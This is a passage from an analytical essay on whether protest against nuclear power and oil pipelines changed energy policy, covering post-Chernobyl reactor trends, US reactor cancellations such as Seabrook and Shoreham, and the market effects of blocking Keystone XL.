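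In France, 40,000 to 60,000 people marched in July 1977 against a fast-breeder reactor at Creys-Malville. The march turned into a battle with the police in which one protester died, and the movement lost much of its credibility with the public. It got no help from the political parties. The Socialists were divided, and the national debate was mostly about who should own the industry and profit from it. The courts didn't help either. France had no atomic energy law that set out safety principles, so judges considered little beyond procedure, and opponents lost nearly every case they brought between 1975 and 1981, over more than 14 planned plants. When the Socialists won power in 1981, they canceled one fiercely contested plant, at Plogoff in Brittany, and left the rest of the program almost intact. The Creys-Malville reactor closed after a coalition that included the Greens took office in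 1997, but by then it also had a long record of breakdowns.

Italian voters have rejected nuclear power twice. In November 1987, a year and a half after Chernobyl, they repealed laws that let the state impose sites on unwilling towns and that paid towns to host plants. Closing existing reactors was not on the ballot, but the government closed them all by 1990. In June 2011, three months after Fukushima, about 94% voted against the attempt by Silvio Berlusconi's government to restart nuclear power. Before Chernobyl, by Kolb's count, Italy had given up only a quarter of its program.

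### Protest or accidents?

Italy's votes, Sweden's referendum and Germany's final decision all followed disasters abroad. To estimate Chernobyl's effect, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared the yearly growth in the number of operating reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. In the 15 that were democracies in 1985, growth fell by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year per country, depending on the method. In the other 19, it did not fall under the simplest method and fell by about 0.3 a year under the other two.

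Chernobyl probably caused only part of the drop. Most reactors that joined the grid in the late 1980s had been under construction since the 1970s, so a sudden fall in their number can't be mainly due to companies ordering fewer reactors after April 1986. An earlier version of the paper, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), attributes the fall to longer construction delays in democracies, which could have reduced the number that quickly. But the method compares every year since 1986 with every year before, so its estimate also includes the effects of slower growth in demand, cheap natural gas, Fukushima, and a collapse in American orders that began in the 1970s.

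The study also leaves out the countries where opponents won outright, because Austria, Denmark, Ireland and Norway never had an operating nuclear plant. Opponents in all four won before Chernobyl, and in most of them before Three Mile Island could have had much influence, so accidents can't explain those results.

Makarin and colleagues doubt that fear alone explains what followed Chernobyl. In the United States, members of Congress who received more money from fossil fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, but only after the accident. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions began to speak against it much more often. Companies and unions that competed with nuclear power may have used the accident more effectively than protesters did.

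Koopmans and Duyvendak examined the same accident from the protesters' side. Fallout varied greatly from place to place, and in the first weeks nobody could say which country had suffered most. Protest surged in West Germany, where opponents were already campaigning against a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. That campaign had drawn 80,000 people less than a month before the accident, and the Social Democrats had turned against the plant in 1984. In France, where no large party opposed nuclear power, officials told the public there was no danger, and protest hardly grew. Finland received one of the highest average doses in Western Europe, yet it kept its reactors and later built another.

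Dutch protesters barely reacted either, but for a different reason. With an election weeks away, the government quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and the few rallies drew only a few dozen people each. A count of protests would miss this concession, although the government had good reason to remember how large the movement had been a few years earlier.

Accidents and protest therefore seem to have changed policy together. An accident gave politicians a reason to change course, and they were more likely to do so where a movement had already divided the parties. This makes it impossible to assign each a fixed share of the effect. The clearest evidence that protest itself mattered comes from the 1970s: Wyhl, the German licensing stop, and the Danish and Irish plans that governments dropped before they had spent much.

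### What replaced the reactors

The best evidence on what replaces closed reactors comes from Germany. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) studied the closure of more than half of the country's nuclear capacity after Fukushima. It used hourly power plant records and machine learning to estimate how electricity would have been supplied if the reactors had kept running. Coal plants and net imports of electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear output.

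German wind and solar power grew quickly in the same years, but Germany was subsidizing both regardless of the reactor closures. If the reactors had stayed open, the new wind and solar farms would have replaced more coal power.

Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution. Their 2019 draft gave a higher figure of about $12 billion. They conclude that the benefits could exceed the cost only if one greatly overestimated the danger of a nuclear accident.

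Other sources replaced nearly all the power from Germany's closed reactors, so the replacement share, r, was close to 1 and the country's power supply lost little. The German nuclear industry, however, lost nearly everything, because it built no reactors elsewhere to make up for the closures. Austria built a coal plant at Dürnrohr, a few kilometers from Zwentendorf, to replace the idle reactor. Denmark relied mainly on coal through the 1980s and became a leader in wind power only later.

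Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown in nuclear power after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution. They warn against taking the number literally, and it relies on the problematic assumption that one accident caused the whole slowdown.

### Where companies kept building

Reactors worldwide generated a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, about 9% of all electricity, according to IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* (2026). Output in Asia was about two and a half times its 2012 level, but 2012 was a low starting point because Japan had shut down nearly all its reactors after Fukushima. China had 64 reactors and was building 37 more. IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports ten construction starts in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Chinese and Russian designs accounted for 94%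 of construction starts over the past decade.

The center of the nuclear industry moved to China, but the reactors themselves were not displaced from Europe, because China would have built plants for its own growing demand whatever happened at Wyhl. Builders in China gained the practice that European and American builders lost, and China now completes reactors in far less time than Western countries do. Protest in Europe had little chance of preventing China's expansion. At most it affected which countries' companies lead the industry.

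Not all of Asia followed China. Taiwan, a democracy with a strong antinuclear movement and a governing party committed to ending nuclear power, closed its last reactor in May 2025.

### Did the effect last?

Many governments have since changed their minds. PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) describes a worldwide revival, which war in the Middle East has strengthened. Among the places where opponents had once won a phase-out, a ban or a halt to new plants, the changes up to the end of 2025 were uneven:

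| Place | Earlier decision | Position by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Ban after the 1978 vote | Ban still in force |
| Belgium | Phase-out law of 2003 | Parliament repealed the law in May 2025, but three reactors closed that year |
| Denmark | Parliament gave up nuclear power in the 1980s | Government studying small modern reactors |
| Germany | Phase-out laws of 2002 and 2011 | All reactors closed, none restarted |
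| Italy | Votes of 1987 and 2011 | Cabinet had approved a bill to allow new reactors |
| Sweden | Phase-out after the 1980 vote | Parliament dropped the phase-out in 2010 and approved state aid for new reactors in 2025 |
| Switzerland | Vote of 2017 against new plants | Government had proposed lifting the ban |
| Taiwan | Phase-out by 2025 | Most voters in an August 2025 referendum backed restarting a reactor, but too few took part |

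A parliament can repeal a ban on nuclear power quickly, but a reactor takes many years to build, and a country that has stopped building has to find engineers, suppliers and lenders again. Sweden dropped its phase-out in 2010 but had no new reactor under construction 15 years later. Six of the 12 reactors it had finished by 1985 have closed, mainly because their owners found them unprofitable.

The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Outlook Report 2026* (2026) finds that the world's nuclear capacity would triple by 2050 if every country met its government's targets and existing plants kept running. The association, which represents the industry, acknowledges that this would eventually require building about six times as fast as now. It counts eleven construction starts in 2025, one more than the IEA, all in China and Russia.

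## Did protest or economics end the nuclear building boom in the United States?

American utilities had ordered 251 reactors by the end of 1978, and then they stopped ordering. By the end of 1982 they had canceled 100 of them, which made up about 45% of the capacity ordered, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). Most of the collapse came too early for protest or the Three Mile Island accident to explain it. Protest against nuclear power peaked around the time of the accident, in March 1979.

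### Orders collapsed in 1975

The agency counted a reactor as ordered once a utility agreed to buy the reactor and its steam equipment. Announcing a plant, or paying $125,000 to apply for a permit, committed a company to very little.

| Years | Reactors ordered | Reactors canceled |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1971 | 131 | 0 |
| 1972–74 | 107 | 14 |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 38 |
| 1979–82 | 0 | 48 |

Utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. By the end of 1978, three months before the Three Mile Island accident, they had canceled 52 reactors. Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American cancellations from 1960 to 2010 came before the accident. That share would be higher in a count ending in 1982, because utilities kept canceling reactors after that year.

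Mass protest also came too late to cause the collapse in reactor orders, since the national wave that Giugni counted began a year afterward, in 1976. Any effect opponents had on the collapse must have come mainly through hearings and lawsuits.

Utilities canceled 52 reactors before 1979, all before construction began, so giving them up was fairly cheap. They canceled another 48 over the next four years, 18 of them under construction. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have influenced some of those later decisions, and it may have ruled out a recovery in orders. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) make the stronger claim that it halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. But the number of reactors ordered and not canceled, including those in operation, had already fallen from a peak of 224 in 1974 to 199 by the end of 1978.

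This decline is hard to see in the number of working reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, 47 reactors opened in the late 1970s and 1980s, more than doubling the country's nuclear capacity. The government had approved construction of all of them before 1977.

### Slower demand and expensive money

Utilities ordered most of their reactors when they expected demand for electricity to double every ten years. The 1973 oil embargo raised the price of electricity and slowed the economy, and demand grew far less than utilities had planned for. In 1972, utilities in New York and New England forecast that peak demand would grow by 7.7% a year. Their forecast for 1982–91 was 1.8% a year, which would increase peak demand by only about a fifth in ten years.

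Utilities also struggled to raise money. Interest on new bonds from utilities with an A credit rating rose from 4.7% in 1965 to 13.4% in 1980. Utility shares fell from more than twice the book value of the companies' assets to about 70% of it, so issuing new shares to pay for a plant hurt existing shareholders. By September 1974, utilities had postponed 70 reactors they had already ordered, which the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6* attributes to weak demand and inflation.

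Slow demand and high interest rates affected coal plants too, yet utilities canceled only 39 plants that would have burned coal, oil or gas, with about a fifth of the capacity of the canceled reactors. According to the Energy Information Administration, the difference arose because reactors took longer to build than coal plants, cost 30% to 100% more, and had less predictable costs. Slow demand explains why utilities needed fewer plants, but the cost and risk of reactors help explain why they cut nuclear power so much more than coal.

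The agency also collected the utilities' own reasons for the 100 cancellations. Most cited more than one.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | 52 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Another source of power became cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused its approval | 6 |

No utility gave regulation as its only reason. Public opposition had no category of its own, but the agency's notes on individual reactors mention opponents, a state law or a state refusal in 14 cases:

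- Opponents objected to the effect on Cayuga Lake of a plant in upstate New York, and to the use of the Hudson River to cool two more reactors.
- Consumer groups prolonged a review of the Bailly reactor in Indiana until its construction permit ran out.
- A 1976 California law barred new plants until the country had settled how to deal with nuclear waste, which contributed to the end of four reactors.
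- State authorities refused or withdrew approval for the other six.

These 14 reactors totaled about 15 gigawatts, or 6% of the capacity that utilities had ordered. This is only a rough guide to the effect of opposition. Some of the state refusals probably had nothing to do with protest, since officials doubted that the power was needed, but the count also leaves out any reactor that opponents delayed until its owner lost interest.

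Utilities also had a reason to blame cancellations on falling demand or the government rather than their own managers, because regulators let them charge customers for a canceled plant only if they had spent the money prudently. Mismanagement is not among the five main reasons. Accounts of the same decision can also differ. Georgia Power canceled two reactors at its Vogtle site in 1974, and Power Magazine reports that the company cited citizen opposition and changing regulations. The Energy Information Administration's list includes lower demand and financial trouble.

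### Why reactors became so expensive

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covers plants that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. Including interest and adjusted for inflation, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75.

About three-quarters of that increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment. The rest came from interest and prices that rose faster than inflation during construction. Delay adds to a plant's cost mainly through interest, as the formula for the cost of delay showed, so delay alone can't explain most of the increase. But the agency warned that interest looked unusually cheap in its data, because inflation exceeded interest rates in five of the years from 1971 to 1981. Delay cost much more after 1981, when the owners of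 Seabrook and Shoreham had to wait.

Slow projects also tended to use more labor and materials. The agency suspected that the cause was things it could not measure that went along with long construction times, such as design changes, new safety requirements and low productivity, rather than slowness itself. Utilities that managed their own construction also spent less, and their costs fell as they gained experience.

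Many utilities had also ordered reactors without knowing what they would cost. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) notes that utilities bought every American commercial plant between 1963 and 1975, but the first of those plants did not open until 1968 and 1969. Utilities consistently underestimated the cost.

Later researchers have disagreed about how much of the increase Three Mile Island caused. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007), Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman calculated the cost of producing electricity at 99 American reactors, including construction, interest, fuel and operation. Costs rose both before and after the accident, but they did not estimate how much protest or any other cause contributed.

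In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus concluded instead that nuclear power does not inevitably become more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarizes their study of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of those ever built. (Lovering and Nordhaus worked for the institute, which favors nuclear power.) Costs rose much less in most of the other countries than in the United States, and in South Korea they fell. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again* reports their comparison of American reactors finished before the accident with those under construction when it happened. The typical reactor in the later group cost 2.8 times as much, before interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build.

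Those ratios probably exaggerate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident. The later plants were mostly begun in the 1970s, when costs were already rising, so some would have been more expensive even without it. One of them, St. Lucie 2 in Florida, took only six years to build and was fairly cheap, although its owner worked under the same national rules as the others. This suggests that good management could limit delays and costs.

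Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, objected that Lovering and colleagues had left out interest, a large part of the cost of a slow project. They also thought the French figures were far too low. Including missing items and all the interest would raise the total cost of the French program from €73 billion to €106 billion. The data for South Korea, the only country where costs clearly fell in recent decades, came from the utility that built the reactors and had not been independently audited.

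Koomey and colleagues agree that the accident raised costs through stricter rules and longer construction, but they think the industry was already in serious trouble, and the dates of the cancellations support this view.

#### Dividing the cost into parts

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) traces the rise in construction costs using federal records that break the cost of a standard plant into 61 items. Between 1976 and 1987, 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, although the reactor design stayed the same. Indirect costs include inspections and paperwork for safety rules, but also the cost of a badly run site.

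To separate these causes, they studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor, and compared how much steel and concrete workers installed per hour in different years. This rate fell five to six times faster at nuclear plants than in construction generally, with a sharp drop just after Three Mile Island. A survey of workers at six nuclear plants suggests that problems unrelated to safety also played a part, since missing materials and tools caused 27% of their unproductive time.

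Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed about 30% of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety inspectors and other safety staff interrupting the work. They attributed roughly another 30% to research and redesign, some of it for safety, and most of the rest to declining performance that safety rules had not directly required. Dividing a fall in productivity among these causes takes a good deal of judgment. The containment building's direct cost is also only 3% to 4% of the cost of a plant, so the same shares may not hold for the whole plant.

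No study gives a share for protest itself. The most they offer is the share of costs that protest could have influenced:

| Study | What protest could have influenced |
|---|---|
| Energy Information Administration | Some of the 25% of the increase due to interest and rising prices, and an unknown part of the rest |
| Koomey and Hultman | No breakdown by cause |
| Breakthrough Institute, on Lovering and colleagues | No breakdown by cause, though the accident stands out |
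| Eash-Gates and colleagues | Some of the 30% due to safety interruptions, for one building |

### What opponents changed before 1975

The strongest evidence for an early effect is a lawsuit over the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. Environmental groups challenged the plant's licensing, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, had to examine the environmental effects of each plant and consider alternatives. Pielke cites research showing that the ruling affected 88 reactors that were awaiting permits, under construction or awaiting licenses. The lawsuit raised costs across the industry but did not stop Calvert Cliffs, which opened a few years later.

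The number of federal safety guides on reactor design and construction also rose, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply. Opponents had argued for stricter rules in hearings, but regulators had other reasons to write them. Reactors were getting larger quickly, and unforeseen problems kept appearing at operating plants. A 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama led to new fire protection requirements.

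Kolb's argument about delay also applies here. If hearings and lawsuits had taken less time, more of the 52 reactors canceled before 1979 might have been under construction when demand slowed, and their owners might then have finished them. But utilities were also postponing reactors for their own reasons, and only 6 of the 52 had received permission to begin any work. Orders more likely collapsed because of demand and finance. Opponents probably deepened the collapse somewhat by making plants take longer and cost more.

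After orders had stopped, opponents could still affect the plants under construction. In response to the accident at Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing in 1975, began to require approved evacuation plans before a plant could open. State and local governments normally wrote those plans, so a governor or a county could now hold up a finished reactor by refusing to take part.

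### Seabrook

Public Service Company of New Hampshire planned two reactors on the coast at Seabrook and expected to pay less than $1 billion for both. It received a construction permit in 1976. A group called the Clamshell Alliance organized occupations of the site, and in the spring of 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 of the roughly 2,000 people who took part. Opponents also challenged the plan to pump warm water from the plant into the sea, and in 1978 the NRC briefly stopped construction while federal officials reconsidered that plan.

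The occupations made Seabrook famous but did not stop construction. A dispute over electricity bills may have hurt the company more. The company wanted customers to start paying for the plant before it opened. Governor Meldrim Thomson supported the charge, which was a major issue in the 1978 election that he lost. The next year the state banned such charges, so the company had to keep borrowing while interest rates were rising rapidly.

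By mid-1982 the owners had spent more than $600 million on the second reactor, which was only 15% complete, and the Energy Information Administration listed it among the 13 reactors most likely to be canceled. The owners abandoned it in 1984.

The first reactor was ready in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl accident. Governor Michael Dukakis refused to submit plans for the Massachusetts towns within the ten-mile evacuation zone, and the reactor stood idle for more than three years. By the earlier formula, a wait that long at 10% interest adds more than a third to the cost, and the company's poor credit meant it had to borrow at much higher rates. In January 1988 the company became the first major American utility since the Depression to file for bankruptcy.

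The NRC removed this obstacle in 1987 by changing its rules to let a utility submit its own evacuation plan if local governments refused to cooperate. Opponents helped to bankrupt Seabrook's main owner, but the plant began commercial operation in 1990, at a cost of about $6.5 billion for a single reactor, and is still running.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced a nuclear plant in 1966, expecting it to cost about $75 million. It later chose a larger reactor and a site at Shoreham, on Long Island's north shore. Local opponents fought the plan through several years of hearings, and construction did not begin until 1973. In June 1979, about 15,000 people demonstrated at the site and police arrested around 600.

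LILCO might still have opened the plant if it had not needed an evacuation plan. Long Island is narrow and crowded, and its main roads lead west through New York City. In February 1983, the Suffolk County legislature voted 15 to 1 that the area could not be evacuated safely and refused to take part in planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

The company had problems of its own. A crankshaft in one of the emergency diesel generators broke during tests in 1983. A commenter on Pielke's article, who describes himself as the NRC's former project manager for Shoreham, recalls that the company had to put up a new building with generators from another supplier. He adds that the reactor ran for only two days and never above 5% of full power.

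By the late 1980s the plant had cost more than $5 billion. In 1989, LILCO agreed to sell it to the state for one dollar, and in return the state allowed the company to raise its rates for years to recover most of what it had spent. The NRC granted a full license that April, but LILCO had already agreed not to use it. Workers finished dismantling the reactor in 1994.

Seabrook and Shoreham faced the same federal rules, and both owners had finished a reactor that they couldn't open. The outcomes differed because the states had different powers and interests. Massachusetts could obstruct Seabrook, but it had no control over the plant's main owner, and New Hampshire's government wanted the plant. New York opposed Shoreham and also set LILCO's rates, so it was able to overcome an owner's usual reluctance to abandon a finished plant by making customers pay for it.

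### Diablo Canyon

Pacific Gas and Electric began building at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, in 1968. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had accepted the site to keep a plant off the nearby Nipomo Dunes, a decision that split its members. Geologists then identified a major fault about three miles offshore, and a local group, Mothers for Peace, fought the license in hearings. The company had to strengthen the plant against earthquakes.

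In September 1981 protesters blockaded the Diablo Canyon site in California for two weeks, and police arrested about 1,900. The NRC granted a license for low-power tests anyway. Days later, an engineer at Pacific Gas and Electric discovered that the company had used the wrong drawings for some of the earthquake supports. The NRC suspended the license, and repairs and inspections took years. The two reactors opened in 1985 and 1986, after costs rose from an early estimate of about $320 million to more than $5 billion. The error accounted for much of the final delay, though regulators might have paid less attention to earthquakes if opponents had not raised the issue for years.

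Opponents appeared to win in 2016, when the company agreed with environmental groups and unions to close the reactors as their licenses expired in 2024 and 2025. It expected solar and wind power to grow and its own sales to fall. But California had blackouts during a heat wave in August 2020, and in 2022 the legislature voted to let the reactors run until 2029 and 2030. The state, which had banned new plants in 1976, also lent the company money to keep the reactors open.

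### What utilities built instead

Coal met much of the demand that utilities had expected reactors to meet. American coal plants generated over 400 terawatt-hours more in 1990 than in 1980, while nuclear output rose by a little over 300. Utilities would have built some of the coal plants anyway, because they had planned to build both coal and nuclear plants.

In a few cases, regulators or utilities explicitly looked to coal to replace planned reactors. Wisconsin regulators rejected the Tyrone reactor in 1979 because they doubted it was needed, and in the same decision they ordered a study of a coal plant on the site. New York officials preferred a coal plant to two reactors at Jamesport on Long Island, but the utility, LILCO, never built the coal plant. A New England utility dropped two reactors after concluding that it could meet demand by saving electricity and converting existing plants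 to coal.

Utilities could also replace a canceled reactor by running their older plants more instead of building new ones. In 1983 the Energy Information Administration thought that many of the canceled reactors would have saved money if completed, mainly by replacing power from oil and gas. Long Island depended heavily on oil, so oil and gas plants generated most of the power that the Shoreham reactor would have supplied.

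Reactors that utilities dropped because demand had stopped growing don't count as blocked by protest. For the reactors that opponents did stop, the replacement share, r, was probably close to 1 for electricity supply, because other plants could provide the power. If opponents had blocked all 14 reactors in the agency's notes, which totaled 15 gigawatts, and r was 0.9, the country would have lost about 1.5 gigawatts of supply. The nuclear industry would have lost all 15 gigawatts, because utilities were not building reactors elsewhere to replace them.

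The effect on pollution could have been large, but estimates depend heavily on how many reactors utilities would have built. Poberejsky and Gex calculate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million early deaths. They start from a goal of 1,000 American nuclear plants by 2000, but utilities never had more than 224 reactors running, under construction or on order at once.

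## Did blocking pipelines keep oil and gas in the ground?

Unlike opponents of reactors, who usually object to the reactor itself, many pipeline opponents object to the oil or gas the pipeline would carry and want companies to leave more of it underground. A blocked pipeline does less to achieve that goal when there is displacement or substitution, or when producers in other countries pump more oil to make up the difference.

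### Keystone XL from 2008 to 2026

Alberta's oil sands contain bitumen, a tar-like oil that takes more energy to extract than most crude. In September 2008 the Calgary company TransCanada, now TC Energy, asked the US government for permission to build Keystone XL, a new pipeline that would carry that oil south. A pipeline that crosses the border needs a presidential permit, and the State Department judges whether the pipeline serves the national interest. In October 2010 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, said the department was inclined to approve it.

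Nebraskans of both parties objected to the route of the Keystone XL pipeline, which crossed the Sand Hills, a region of grassy dunes above a large aquifer. Climate campaigners made the pipeline a test of President Obama's climate policy, and in late summer 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House. In November, four days after thousands of protesters encircled the building, the State Department put off its decision so it could study routes around the Sand Hills. Congress then set a 60-day deadline, and the administration denied the permit because it couldn't complete a proper review in time.

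TransCanada split the project in two. The southern part, from Oklahoma to the Gulf Coast, crossed no border, so the company built it without a presidential permit. In May 2012 it applied again for a permit for the northern part, which would now run 875 miles from Montana to Nebraska and carry up to 830,000 barrels a day. The State Department's *Final Supplemental Environmental Impact Statement for the Keystone XL Project* (2014) records 1.5 million public comments on the previous draft.

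Obama rejected the pipeline in November 2015, weeks before the Paris climate conference. John Kerry, by then secretary of state, argued that approving it would damage American credibility in climate negotiations, not that it would raise Alberta's output much. President Trump granted a permit in 2017, but a federal judge in Montana halted the project in November 2018 because the government's review had gaps. Trump issued a new permit in 2019, and Alberta's government invested more than C$1 billion. Construction was under way when President Biden revoked the permit on his first day in office, in January 2021. TC Energy abandoned the project that June.

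The pipeline would probably have been built without the protests. Clinton's remark suggests that the department would have approved it in 2011 if nobody had campaigned against it, and the department's own studies gave it little reason to refuse. Opponents still needed a sympathetic president, and lawsuits helped delay construction until one took office. If TC Energy had started building in 2017, Biden would have faced a working pipeline instead of an unfinished one.

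TC Energy lost billions of dollars on the project and later moved its oil pipelines into a separate company, South Bow. According to Krugel (2026), in *A look back at the Keystone XL pipeline drama*, South Bow had said that it had "moved on" from Keystone XL. But in the spring of 2026 it asked oil companies to bid for space on a new line, Prairie Connector. *Explainer-Why is Trump talking about the Keystone XL oil pipeline?* (Stephenson, 2026) describes it as a 550,000-barrel-a-day project from Alberta to Wyoming that would reuse some of the Keystone XL pipe already in the ground in Canada. South Bow's partner is the American company Bridger Pipeline. South Bow plans to decide on the project in 2027, and its chief executive first wants proof that a presidential permit is "durable". The 2021 decision therefore still makes investors cautious.

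The new line has opponents too. Landowners could earn money from it, but tribal leaders fear a spill (Juhlin, Mabie and Olness 2026, *In eastern Montana, a new oil pipeline comes with perils*). In July 2026 a Montana agency overturned a waiver for the project, after the environmental law group Earthjustice had pressed for the financial and environmental data that the state requires (Anchondo 2026, *Montana agency overturns waiver for Bridger pipeline project*).

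On December 3, 2026, while signing a law to speed up large energy projects, Trump promised that Keystone XL would be completed. According to Associated Press' *Fact Focus* (2026), the original project is unlikely to go ahead, though a modified line along part of its route, Prairie Connector, is moving forward. It would have about two-thirds of the original capacity. Williams (2026), in *Keystone Oil Pipeline Returns to US-Canada Trade Talks*, estimates that it could raise Canadian crude exports to the United States by about 12%.

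### Would the oil have traveled another way?

The State Department concluded in 2014 that Keystone XL was "unlikely to significantly impact the rate of extraction in the oil sands." It expected other pipelines to carry the oil instead, or trains if nobody built new ones. Coleman, writing on a University of Calgary law blog, notes that the department held this view even for a case in which every new pipeline out of Alberta failed, including those to Canada's own coasts.

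The conclusion depends on how much more rail costs than pipelines. A critique, *Keystone XL Pipeline (KXL)* (2014), puts the department's estimate of the extra cost without Keystone XL at only $8 a barrel. The consultancy IHS Markit thought that investment in better rail facilities could bring the gap within $6. Part of the reason is that producers must thin bitumen with lighter liquids, which make up about 30% of the mixture, before it can flow through a pipeline. Trains can carry it with less, according to Petroleum News. However, Carbon Tracker, a think tank that studies the financial risks of fossil fuels, doubted that oil companies had committed to enough rail shipments at the prices of the time.

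The department made an exception for oil prices between $65 and $75 a barrel, when it said a lack of pipelines could reduce output by more than Keystone XL's capacity. To see why, suppose an oil sands project breaks even at $65 a barrel with a pipeline and $73 by rail. If oil sells for $100, the company builds either way, and if it sells for $55, the company does not build at all, so the missing pipeline changes the decision only between $65 and $73.

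In *The Most Important Part of the Keystone XL Environmental Impact Statement*, Levi considered this case even less likely than the department did. Forecasts of cheap oil depended partly on Alberta producing a lot of it. If the oil stayed in Alberta, the world price would rise, and some of the blocked projects would become profitable again.

Oil then fell below $65 a barrel before the end of 2014 and averaged about $49 in 2015, for reasons that had little to do with Keystone XL. It averaged about $65 in 2018 and $68 in 2021, within the range the department had treated as unlikely. The department's general conclusion could still be right, but its exception for prices in that range mattered far more than almost anyone assumed in early 2014.

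### How much less oil does the world burn?

If no other route replaces a blocked pipeline and some oil stays in the ground, the world price rises slightly. Drivers and factories then use a little less oil, while producers elsewhere pump a little more. This extra pumping, called leakage, cancels part of the cut in production.

Economists describe these responses with elasticities. Let d be the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and s the percentage by which other producers raise output. If Alberta withholds X barrels a day from a world that uses Q, the price rises by some fraction p, until lower consumption and extra output together fill the gap:

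d·p·Q + s·p·Q = X

This gives p·Q = X / (d + s). The fall in consumption is d·p·Q, so

fall in consumption = X × d / (d + s)

The remaining share, s / (d + s), is leakage. With d = 0.3 and s = 0.2, world consumption falls by 0.6 barrels for each barrel withheld, and other producers supply the remaining 0.4. In 2014 the world used about 93 million barrels a day, so withholding Keystone XL's full 830,000 barrels a day would have raised the price by about 1.8%, or $1.80 on a $100 barrel.

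Erickson and Lazarus (2014), in *Impact of the Keystone XL pipeline on global oil markets*, used a simple model of this kind and arrived at the same figure, 0.6 barrels of extra consumption for each barrel of added supply. Their upper estimate of the pipeline's extra greenhouse gas emissions was 110 million tonnes a year, while the State Department's range was 1.3 to 27.4 million, according to Lattanzio (2014) in *Keystone XL*. The department assumed that each barrel of oil sands crude would replace a barrel of some other crude, so it counted only the difference in emissions between the two. Erickson and Lazarus also counted the additional oil that people would burn because of lower prices. The pipeline could carry about 300 million barrels a year, which would raise consumption by about 180 million barrels. At roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per barrel, from the well to the exhaust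 pipe, this comes to about 90 million tonnes, most of their upper estimate.

The two estimates are less contradictory than they look. Replying to critics, including Levi, Lazarus and Erickson (2014) gave a range of 0 to 110 million tonnes, depending on how much additional production the pipeline would cause. If other routes would have carried all the oil anyway, blocking the pipeline saves nothing. Both effects fit in one line, with r as the replacement share, here the fraction of the pipeline's capacity that other routes out of Alberta make up:

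fall in world consumption = capacity × (1 − r) × d / (d + s)

| d | s | Fall per barrel withheld | Keystone XL, r = 0 | Keystone XL, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 498,000 barrels a day | 50,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 623,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 277,000 | 28,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.14 | 119,000 | 12,000 |

The share of missing barrels that other producers replace depends only on the ratio of s to d. If both double, the price moves half as much, but the same number of barrels are replaced. Estimates of both vary widely, and s depends partly on politics. Saudi Arabia and its OPEC partners could replace every missing barrel to keep the price steady, which would make s very large and the effect close to zero. Or they could leave their output unchanged and benefit from the higher price. The growth of American shale oil has probably raised s since 2014, because companies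 can drill shale wells within months. That would put the fall in consumption below 0.6 today.

In the table, raising r from 0 to 0.9 changes the result by a factor of ten, while varying the elasticities across their plausible range changes it by a factor of about five. The main disagreement therefore seems to be over whether Alberta's oil found another way out.

### Other oil pipelines

Opponents fought several other large oil pipelines in the same years, and gas pipelines in the Appalachian states.

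| Pipeline | Capacity | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dakota Access, North Dakota to Illinois | 470,000 barrels of oil a day at first | Opened June 2017 | New president granted the last permit |
| Northern Gateway, Alberta to the Pacific | 525,000 barrels a day | Dropped 2016 | Court ruling, then a new government's refusal |
| Energy East, Alberta to the Atlantic | 1.1 million barrels a day | Dropped 2017 | Cheap oil, competing pipelines and a tougher review |
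| Trans Mountain expansion, Alberta to the Pacific | 590,000 extra barrels a day | Opened May 2024 | Canada's government bought it |
| Atlantic Coast, West Virginia to North Carolina | 1.5 billion cubic feet of gas a day | Dropped 2020 | Lawsuits and rising cost |
| Mountain Valley, West Virginia to Virginia | 2 billion cubic feet of gas a day | Opened June 2024 | Congress overrode the courts |

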